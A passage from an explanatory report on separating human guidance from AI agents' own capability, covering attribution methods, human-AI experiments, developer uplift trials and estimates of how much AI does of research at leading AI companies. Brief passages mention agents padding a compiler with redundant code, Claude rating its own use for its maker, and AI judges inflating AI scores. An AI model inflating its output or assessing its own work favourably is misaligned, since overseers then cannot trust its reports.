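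Some cases fall in between. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR slightly modified its harness for OpenAI's o1, and METR now chooses among several harnesses for each new model. Adapting the harness is fair if the aim is to find the most a model can do, because a model that struggles with one command format may do well with another. But it makes comparisons between models less exact, because each score depends on both the model and its harness. To compare the models alone, researchers would have to use the same harness for all of them and accept that it may suit some better than others.

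Even a general harness contains human ideas about how to work, such as reviewing a draft before submitting it. The run is still unaided, but these ideas affect what people can conclude from it. If an agent succeeds only when its harness prompts it to check its work, the model and harness together can do the job without help, but this success does not show that the model would check its work unprompted.

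## How can the effect of human guidance be separated from the system's own capability?

Carlini's compiler, Anthropic's shop and most other well-known projects had human help. Testing an agent unaided measures how often it succeeds alone, but not how much the help mattered in those projects. To measure that, researchers have to do the same work with and without the help, and ideally also without the AI.

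### The agent, the person and both together

Suppose researchers collect 100 faults in programs like the shop's invoicing software. An agent tries to repair all of them alone. One group of developers tries to repair them without AI, and another group works with the agent. The researchers assign developers to the groups at random, since the strongest might otherwise all choose to work with the agent. No developer gets the same fault twice, because someone who has repaired a fault already knows the answer. All developers have the same time limit, and a repair counts only if it passes hidden tests.

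In this invented example, the agent alone repairs 30 of the faults, developers without AI repair 20, and developers with the agent repair 80. Even if the agent and the unassisted developers repaired entirely different faults, they would have repaired only 50 between them. Barring luck, at least 30 of the 80 repairs therefore required the two to work together.

The AI's share of the work depends on the order of counting, so these figures can't support a claim such as "AI did most of the work". If we add the AI first, the number of repairs rises from 0 to 30, so the AI contributes 30. If we start with the developers and add the AI last, the number rises from 20 to 80, so the AI contributes 60.

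The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each participant's contribution over every possible order:

AI: ½ × (30 − 0) + ½ × (80 − 20) = 45

Person: ½ × (20 − 0) + ½ × (80 − 30) = 35

| Order of counting | AI's contribution | Person's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 30 | 50 |
| Person first | 60 | 20 |
| Average of the two orders | 45 | 35 |

The AI's share of the 80 repairs is therefore 38%, 75% or 56%, and the data give no reason to prefer one figure. The figures differ because 30 of the repairs needed both participants. The Shapley value credits each participant with half of those repairs. This convention may be a fair way to split a reward, but the experiment did not show that the AI made 15 of them. If neither could repair anything alone and they repaired 80 faults together, the Shapley value would credit each with 40, although removing either would leave no repairs.

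The AI's share also depends on who works with it. If novices replaced the developers and repaired 2 faults alone and 35 with the agent, the AI's Shapley value would be 31.5 out of 35, or 90%, even though the agent is the same. A higher share can simply mean that the AI worked with less skilled people. Publishing all three success rates (people alone, the agent alone and both together) and describing the people who took part is more informative than publishing the share alone.

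### What experiments with all three conditions found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. It distinguishes "augmentation", where people with AI do better than people alone, from "synergy", where the combination does better than either alone.

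Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, the experiments showed augmentation but not synergy. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

One set of experiments in the collection varied the task but kept the interface, the participant pool and the AI system's accuracy the same.

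| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Without the AI-only condition, the hotel review study would have reported that people and AI work well together, since people gained 14 points with the AI's help. But people who overruled the AI made its results 4 points worse. In the bird task, people added 17 points to the AI's score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. This fits the wider collection, where combinations gained 0.46 when people alone did better than the AI alone, and lost 0.54 when the AI did better.

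These averages are weak evidence about today's agents. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, and about 85% of the results came from choices among fixed options. When people had to create something, such as a text or an image, the average gain was 0.19, but this could be chance because there were only 34 results. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that people or AI could not attempt alone, including those where combining the two matters most.

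### Adding help in steps

Few experiments on agents include people working alone. Most compare an agent that gets help with the same agent without it. Researchers learn more from such a comparison if they add the help in steps and record the score at each. For the invoice fault, the steps might be:

| Help | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Task only | A customer's complaint about the price of a discounted order |
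| General advice | A suggestion to reproduce the fault before changing any code |
| Subtasks | Instructions to find where the program computes tax, find out why it does so twice, and then correct it |
| Expert hint | The information that the discount function calls the tax function again |
| Live correction | A developer who watches the agent and stops wrong edits |

Each level of guidance needs a new session, or the agent will still have the earlier hints. If general advice raises the score sharply, the agent could already do the work but approached it poorly. If the score rises only after the expert hint, the person has supplied the diagnosis, and the agent has shown only that it can write the correction.

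An early test of this kind was *Cybench* (2024), a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. In each, the agent must break into a system and find a secret piece of text. In the unguided version, it receives only the task. In the guided version, it answers a series of questions, such as which file contains the account credentials, and only its answer to the last, the secret text, counts toward the score.

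With the questions, four of the eight models scored higher, three scored lower and one scored the same. GPT-4o's score rose from 12.5% to 17.5% and Llama 3.1 405B's from 7.5% to 15%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 17.5% to 15%. One task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so most of the changes amount to one or two tasks. The step limit also differed. An agent could take 15 steps in total without guidance but five per question with it, so an agent that did better may have benefited from the extra steps.

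Hints that contain real insight can have a much larger effect. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) tested GPT-4o on hard workplace tasks and gave it tiers of hints that each simplified the planning. The average score rose from 0.24 to 0.83, whereas letting the agent learn from several rounds of its own experience added only 0.04. The experiment shows that an impressive result can depend on a few sentences of advice, though the gap may be much smaller for current models, since GPT-4o dates from 2024.

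*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the same tasks with different amounts of human participation. The table shows the success rates of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, in two fields.

| Human participation | Coding | Research proposals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 13.3% |
| Equal partnership | 52.2% | 66.7% |
| Person leads | 63.5% | 70.0% |

For the last row, the "person" gave relevant information at a fixed point without waiting for a question. This added 11 points in coding but only 3 in research, where partnership had already brought most of the gain. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the five models tested, gained nothing from a partner on average across all six fields. A system needs some capability of its own to use advice, which is another reason the person's and the system's contributions cannot simply be added together.

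Wu and colleagues also report a "rescue rate", the share of tasks an agent failed alone but completed with a partner. This figure can be misleading on its own because it leaves out tasks the agent completed alone but failed with a partner. With a partner, GPT-4.1 completed 7.7% of the airline booking tasks it had failed alone, but its overall success rate fell from 16.1% to 9.7%. Across 31 tasks, these rates imply that it gained two successes and lost four of its original five. The sample is tiny, and each task had only one run in each condition.

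GPT-4.1 simulated the people in this benchmark and also judged much of the work. A simulated partner can test whether an agent uses information it lacked at the start, but it is a poor test of what an experienced engineer adds by noticing something that nobody wrote into the script.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta's AI research laboratory, used real researchers and a more open-ended task. An agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was asked to create tests that would be difficult for other AI agents. Lower scores by those agents meant better work, provided that AI judges also found the test valid, since the agent could otherwise succeed by writing impossible questions.

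With no human direction, the agent produced a test on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98%. When a person specified in one sentence what to measure (whether a reply to a reviewer resolves the reviewer's criticism), Opus 5 scored 83.1%. When the person wrote detailed instructions and chose the source material, it scored 65.9%. On another subject, whether agents avoid research ideas that have already failed, the more detailed guidance lowered the score only from 90.7% to 84.4%.

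These results suggest that people still contribute a lot to deciding what a good test should contain, but the steps do not fully isolate the effect of human advice. The undirected agent chose its own subject, so its task was different, and Li and colleagues ran it only once. The detailed version added source material as well as instructions, and either could have produced the improvement.

### Help that the agent has to ask for

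In these experiments, people mostly decided what help to give. In ordinary work, an agent often has to notice that it needs help. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice this, using 300 programming and database tasks in which they had removed or obscured three to five essential facts each. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of races but does not define "quick".

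The agents attempted the tasks with all the facts, without them, and without them but with a tool for asking a simulated person questions. A language model played this person and supplied a missing fact only when the agent asked about it. Trinh and colleagues counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, all facts | Database tasks, may ask | Programming tasks, all facts | Programming tasks, may ask |
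|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

Two of the models do equally well on database tasks when they have all the facts, but one succeeds three times as often when it must ask for them. A person who writes complete instructions compensates for this difference, so tests that use such instructions don't reveal it. Trinh and colleagues selected tasks that agents could hardly ever pass without the missing facts, so the size of the drop in success doesn't show how often real instructions have such gaps. Models have also improved since early 2026.

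Researchers can also set in advance how soon an agent asks for help. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) varied the number of failures an agent could have before it called on an expert. When the task was to craft a stone pickaxe, raising the limit from one failure to three cut the expert's share of the work from nearly 30% to 10%. In the simpler task of crafting a wooden sword, the agent still succeeded every time with a limit of five. Testing several limits can show how little help is enough, which a single comparison between runs with and without help would miss.

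A person's involvement can also make a task harder. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 114 telephone support problems, such as restoring a customer's mobile data. The agent had to tell a simulated customer what to press in the standard version, but operated the phone itself in another. Having to work through the customer lowered the success rates of two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 by 18 percentage points and o4-mini by 25.

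In a further version, the agent had to work through the customer but received the correct sequence of actions. Both models did better than in the standard version, and o4-mini gained more. Comparing the three versions separates the difficulty of finding the solution from the difficulty of getting someone else to carry it out. Adding a detailed workflow slightly improved results when the agent had to find the solution, but made them worse when it already had the correct sequence. Barres and colleagues suggest that the extra text confused the agent.

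Agents also tended to do better when the simulated customer was an office administrator comfortable with phones than when it was a retired librarian who found them overwhelming. The simulated customers made mistakes in 16% of the conversations that Barres and colleagues reviewed, and in 6% the mistake made the problem impossible to solve. Some of the agents' apparent failures to guide people were therefore caused by the simulation.

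### Choosing among an agent's attempts

A person can raise an agent's success rate without giving it any advice, by choosing among its attempts. Suppose an agent repairs the invoicing program correctly in 10% of attempts, and a developer runs it ten times and can recognise a correct repair. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Picking one of the ten at random would give a correct repair only 10% of the time, so the developer's ability to recognise the right one adds about 55 percentage points.

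The gain may be much smaller in practice because attempts by the same agent are often alike. An average success rate of 10% could mean that the agent always repairs one fault in ten and never repairs the others. Ten attempts at each fault would then still repair only 10% of them. Researchers need to repeat the same tasks to find out whether the agent succeeds on the same few faults each time or occasionally on many different ones.

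Benchmarks often report whether any of several attempts succeeded, a measure known as pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. Trinh and colleagues, for example, report pass@3. The measure assumes a judge who always finds the successful attempt. In *Cybench*, counting the best of three unguided attempts instead of a single one raised GPT-4o's score from 12.5% to 17.5%, the same increase that the guiding questions had produced.

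Researchers can separate the agent's ability from the developer's judgment by having the agent choose among its ten attempts at each fault before the developer does. If the agent chooses correctly for 40% of the faults and the developer for 65%, the developer's judgment adds 25 percentage points.

### How much AI adds to developers' work

Companies usually want to know what AI adds to the work of their employees. Researchers call this uplift, the change in people's output or speed when they have AI help. An uplift experiment compares people working alone with people using AI, but does not test the AI alone. In the invented example, it would measure the rise from 20 repairs to 80, while a test of the AI alone would measure 30.

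Early experiments found gains for some developers. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises one in which developers with GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a set programming task 55.8% faster than a control group. A larger trial it describes, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, found an average gain of 26%. Junior developers benefited most, and senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

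METR then ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Between February and June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The result attracted attention because it went against earlier findings, but it came from a single trial. An outside analysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, assumed that results would vary between repeated trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, the original trial was compatible with both large speed-ups and large slowdowns.

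METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). New participants were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup.

The trial ran into problems because developers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore tended to miss the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals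 more common. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made the time measurements unreliable.

Randomisation could not correct for the missing tasks, because it applied only to tasks that developers had submitted. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected to go much faster with AI. This supports METR's view that the missing tasks would have raised the average speed-up, though it cannot show by how much.

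One solution is to give everyone the same task. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that adapts an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

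Nobody in that study had to work without AI, which avoids the main reason for refusals. But the study can show only how much better one model is than another when people use them, not how much the people contributed or whether Fable 5 would have done as well alone. It also covers a single task with a clear measure of success.

Trials that randomly assign which model is used are still rare, and most randomised trials compare work with AI to work without it. According to *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), most comparisons of coding agents on GitHub do not control for who uses which agent, so the differences they find combine the effects of the model, the tool and the people using them.

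Surveys give much higher figures than the trials. METR asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how AI had changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. METR is sceptical of the size of these estimates. Part of the gap may also come from a change in what people do. A developer with an agent may build a report that nobody would have paid for before. METR therefore distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before, on the tasks they do now, and in the value of their work. If the report takes one hour with AI instead of ten by hand, the speed-up on that task is tenfold, but the developer gains very little if hardly anyone reads it.

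### What users' expertise contributes

Records of everyday use cover far more people than any trial, but nobody assigns the users at random. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people with more expertise at a task succeeded more often, and the relative gap was wider when something went wrong. In sessions with failed tests, errors or similar trouble, experts still reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else.

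The expertise that mattered was knowledge of the problem. An accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert at that task. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. This suggests users help mainly by knowing what a correct result looks like, much more than by knowing how to write the code.

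Even among the similar sessions that Anthropic compared, experts may have chosen different problems or prepared their files better. Anthropic also had a model rate users' expertise from the same transcript used to judge the session's success, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. The same user may therefore look more expert in a session that goes well than in one that goes badly.

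Anthropic also judged success from the transcript. It required evidence such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit approval, but could not see whether anyone later used the code. Managers had the highest rate of verified success in coding sessions, but Anthropic notes that they may simply be more likely to say when they are satisfied.

To settle more of this, researchers could give experts and novices the same tasks and the same agent, and score the results without knowing who produced them. They could also run the agent alone to see whether novices help at all. The study's records can't show this because every session had a user.

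### A project that nobody can repeat

A team can test how much particular acts of guidance mattered in a large project if it prepares before the work begins. Such a project usually happens only once, so there are no repeated runs to compare. Nobody will build the same compiler with 50 randomly chosen engineers, and the original team would bring what it learned to a second attempt.

The team first needs a log of every intervention, recording the time, the exact words or change, who made it, why, and what the agent had just done. The log should include changes to tests, tools and standing instructions as well as messages, because Carlini's most important interventions were new tests. The team also needs to save the state of the project just before each intervention, including the code, the agent's accumulated text and notes, the settings and the model version.

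The team can then go back to a saved point and let the agent continue without the help. In the compiler project, for example, someone could start from a copy saved just before Carlini used GCC to divide up the Linux kernel, then run ten continuations with that method and ten without, all with the same budget. Suppose eight of the ten runs with the method built a working kernel. If only one of the others did, the method was probably decisive, but if seven did, it mostly saved time. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published such an experiment on the compiler.

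Li and colleagues tested this on a small scale. Their agent was writing a test about faults that quietly make AI training worse. After the agent had worked for five rounds without further advice, they split the run in two. In one continuation, a person looked at the results and told the agent what to do next, and in the other the agent continued alone. The agent, the subject and the source material were identical up to the split. The continuation with advice produced a harder test, but some of the difference may be due to chance because there was only one continuation of each kind.

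An agent may benefit merely from being interrupted, so a fairer rerun replaces the expert's message with a neutral one, such as a request to continue. If either of two hints would have been enough, removing only one changes nothing, and the team might wrongly conclude that neither mattered, so it should also run a version without both. A rerun from a saved point keeps the effects of all earlier guidance, so its success shows only that the agent could manage the rest.

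Full reruns can be expensive. Repeating the whole compiler project ten times would cost about $200,000 in model charges. A team can save money by testing only the interventions it thinks are most important and stopping at an earlier milestone, such as a set number of kernel files compiling correctly.

Another test is to have several novices repeat an expert's work with the same agent, harness and request. If they get similar results, the expert's skill probably mattered little. If they fail, the expert may have supplied something essential, which the log can help to identify. The novices must not have read about the original solution, and the model must not have learned it in training.

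### What a report should include

Most published accounts leave out at least some of the information that readers need to judge the effect of human guidance. A report of work by an AI agent should give:

1. **The choice of task.** Who chose it, why, and which similar tasks the team tried and abandoned.
2. **The system.** The model and its version, the harness, the tools, and any part of them that people made for this task.
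3. **Everything the agent had at the start.** The exact request, standing instructions, tests, examples, and any existing program that does the same job.
4. **The number of attempts.** All runs, including failed and restarted ones, with the success rate for a single attempt.
5. **The selection.** Who or what chose the published result, and by what standard.
6. **Interventions.** Each message, correction, stop, and change to the tests or tools during the work, with its time and author.
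7. **The people.** Their expertise in the subject and the hours they spent, including preparation and checking.
8. **The budget.** Money, running time and computing power, and whether anyone extended the limits partway through.
9. **Checking and approval.** Who verified the result, how, and who had the authority to accept it.
10. **Comparisons.** Results for the agent alone, people alone and both together, with their uncertainty, or a statement that nobody measured them.
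11. **Reruns.** Which interventions the team removed, how many continuations it ran, and what happened.

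## How much of the research at leading AI companies is done by AI?

Nobody has compared people alone, AI alone and the two together across a whole AI company. Many developers in METR's second trial resisted doing half their tasks without AI, and a company with strong competitors would be even less willing to have half its researchers work without it. Estimates of AI's part in research therefore come from ratings of finished work, records of how long agents run, counts of code, surveys of staff and how fast a company's models improve.

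Some figures measure AI's share of the research work, and others measure how much AI speeds up the research. The two can differ a lot. If agents write all the code for a company's experiments, but each experiment then waits a week for computing power, AI does a large share of the work but the research is hardly any faster.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives the most direct estimate of AI's share. The company sampled about 15,000 pieces of work, sorted them into task categories and had Claude rate how much of the work AI had done. By this measure, AI led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. No category that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

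If "led" means roughly the same as AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, people still supervised the 26%, and they led or closely directed most of the rest.

Part of the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may come from how such an index counts, because it classes each piece of work as either led by AI or not. Suppose a task counts as led by AI once AI does more than half of it, and AI's share of a typical task grew from 45% in February to 60% in August. Almost no tasks would count in February and most would in August, although AI's share had grown by only a third. AI's real contribution in February was therefore probably well above 1%. The index also counts pieces of work without weighing their importance, so repairing a script that loads data might count as much as choosing which model to train next.

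*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures. He projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work AI already leads, but it probably is harder, because people tend to delegate the easiest tasks first.

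### Claude as the judge of its own use

Claude was rating work it had helped to do, for the company that sells Claude, so its ratings may be biased. Even an unbiased rater would make mistakes, because it can judge only what the records contain. If a researcher plans an experiment on the walk to the office and then types two sentences to an agent, the agent will appear from the transcript to have done nearly everything.

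Claude can also make mistakes that would push the index too low. In Anthropic's earlier study of other companies' agents, it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. More generally, AI judges can be badly wrong about AI work. On the Remote Labor Index, they gave one model nearly three times its true score.

Even modest errors could make the trend wrong. A newer Claude model might rate the same transcript differently from an older one, so a fair comparison of February with August requires the same model and instructions for both months. As a further check, people and another company's model could each rate a few hundred of the 15,000 pieces without seeing Claude's ratings.

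Anthropic had reasons to prefer a high figure. It was about to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing for slower AI development partly because AI was building its own successors. But its safety policy attaches consequences to fast AI-driven progress, which gives it a reason not to overstate how much of its research AI does. The company plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor this index, along with measurements of how well people oversee agents' actions and how the company divides up its computing power. The evaluators would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

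### OpenAI's agent workdays

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

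The paper's best-known figure is that the research staff ran 3.14 agent workdays for every human workday in mid-August. An agent workday is eight hours of running time, so agents ran for about 25 hours for every eight hours a researcher worked. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this counts running time, not discoveries, successful experiments or better models. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, points out that one agent running day and night for each researcher would produce a ratio of 3 without anyone's ideas getting better. The ratio also rises when agents get slower, as does the length of a single run.

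OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed in November with a wider set of measures, including how researchers divide their time and how many experiments they run. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed in 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

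The differences between categories of work are more informative than the average. Checking a training run mostly means reading measurements and noticing when one looks wrong, and a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a person's time. Inference code has to be correct and fast on thousands of chips. A company could hand nearly all of its training-run checks to AI and still need its engineers for inference code.

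The 46% success rate also makes the announcement of a research intern less impressive, because an agent can complete some tasks that take a person days and still fail more than half of those that take an afternoon. METR's tests suggest that the best public models complete about half of tasks that take a person a working week. OpenAI's agents completed slightly less than half of much shorter tasks from the company's own research, which fits the earlier evidence that agents do worse on messy real work than on clean test tasks.

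Google DeepMind does not appear to have published comparable figures. It has mostly reported individual successes, such as AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time. These show that AI contributes to the company's research, but nobody can calculate AI's share from them without knowing how much research the company does in total.

### Code written by AI

The share of code that AI writes is the figure AI companies publish most often. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges. Benzinga (2026), summarising Anthropic's August risk report, describes the share as a "large majority". Anthropic also reports that each engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years.

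Together, these figures don't even show that people write less code than they used to. If an engineer's total output is eight times what it was and AI writes exactly 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times what the engineer used to write. AI's share would have to exceed 87.5% for the engineer to be writing less than before.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. It also says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, so they lack one obvious reason to inflate the total. Agents may still inflate it, as Carlini's did when they wrote new code for things the compiler could already do.

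Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold increase implies for research. Kwa assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before and applied several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

A simple model shows how the argument works and where it is weak. Suppose research output depends on code and on everything else, with coding having a weight *s* between 0 and 1:

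output = code^*s* × everything else^(1 − *s*)

If code increases eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^*s*, where *s* is the weight given to code. That factor is 2 with a weight of one third and about 2.8 with a weight of one half. But if half of the new lines are padding, code has really increased only fourfold, and the factor at a weight of one third falls to about 1.6. The result therefore depends on the assumption about code quality, which Anthropic questions in its caveat.

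Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code of very low value. Such code still counts in full toward AI's share of the code.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Most of the extra activity had therefore not reached users as new releases. AI companies may turn code into results more efficiently than ordinary software firms, since much research code only has to run one experiment. But their experiments also compete for scarce computing power, which causes delays that ordinary software firms do not have.

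### What staff say about their own speed

Surveys can cover research work that produces no code. Anthropic relied on one in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" when it summarised the results.

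METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but mostly because of evidence outside Anthropic's risk report, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. On the risk report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the risk report also depended heavily on evidence that was not public, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR objected, too, that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it, and that could also be dangerous.

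Staff have reported growing gains from AI. In an Anthropic document discussed in a LessWrong thread started by wunan, the heaviest users reported a median speed-up of two times and a mean of over three. The mean is higher because a few people gave very high answers. Participants in the thread doubted the figures, partly because METR's first trial had found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

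Anthropic later published a productivity figure of four times for Claude Mythos Preview and wrote that it took the number seriously. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined what the figure could mean. On a straightforward reading, Anthropic would be equally happy keeping its AI or giving up AI altogether and having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times their normal speed. Redwood Research considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

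People who answer such a survey may have a narrower speed-up in mind. A researcher who finishes a week's programming in a day could honestly answer "five times", although programming is only part of the job. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog says that asking what share of the work AI does, or how much it speeds up current work, leaves out how AI changes which work a company takes on.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

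Evaluators can measure how fast a company's models improve, rather than adding up individual gains, and then ask how much of any acceleration AI caused. METR did this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work lasted eleven weeks, ended on October 29 and occupied roughly two and a half of its employees. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

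Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. But Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

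Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The evidence that outsiders can examine comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate of progress, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
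|---|---|
| Overall judgment of most of the team | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty about which models to include and how to treat benchmark difficulty. METR said most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the public data alone support the conclusion only weakly.

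METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. A slow period before late 2025 would also exaggerate the acceleration.

The unreleased models suggest that the change is real. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could support the view that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise at its old pace. But the internal models continue the faster trend, and adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. The result surprised people who follow the subject closely, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

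News reports simplified the finding. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks whose answers a benchmark can grade. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the estimate applies to more complex real work.

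### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause, and one researcher said hiring was probably the largest factor.

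The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of the research. If progress runs at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would run at 1.2 times the old rate. AI therefore multiplies the pace by about 1.7. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, derive the same figure from METR's estimates. They now expect AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

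*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) attributes part of the recent speed-up to AI progress having become easier, for example through gains from reinforcement learning. Easier progress would also have helped a company with no AI assistance. Anthropic redacted the evidence METR used to weigh these explanations, so outsiders have little basis for replacing the 80% figure with their own.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right. Cotra did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. The argument has three steps:

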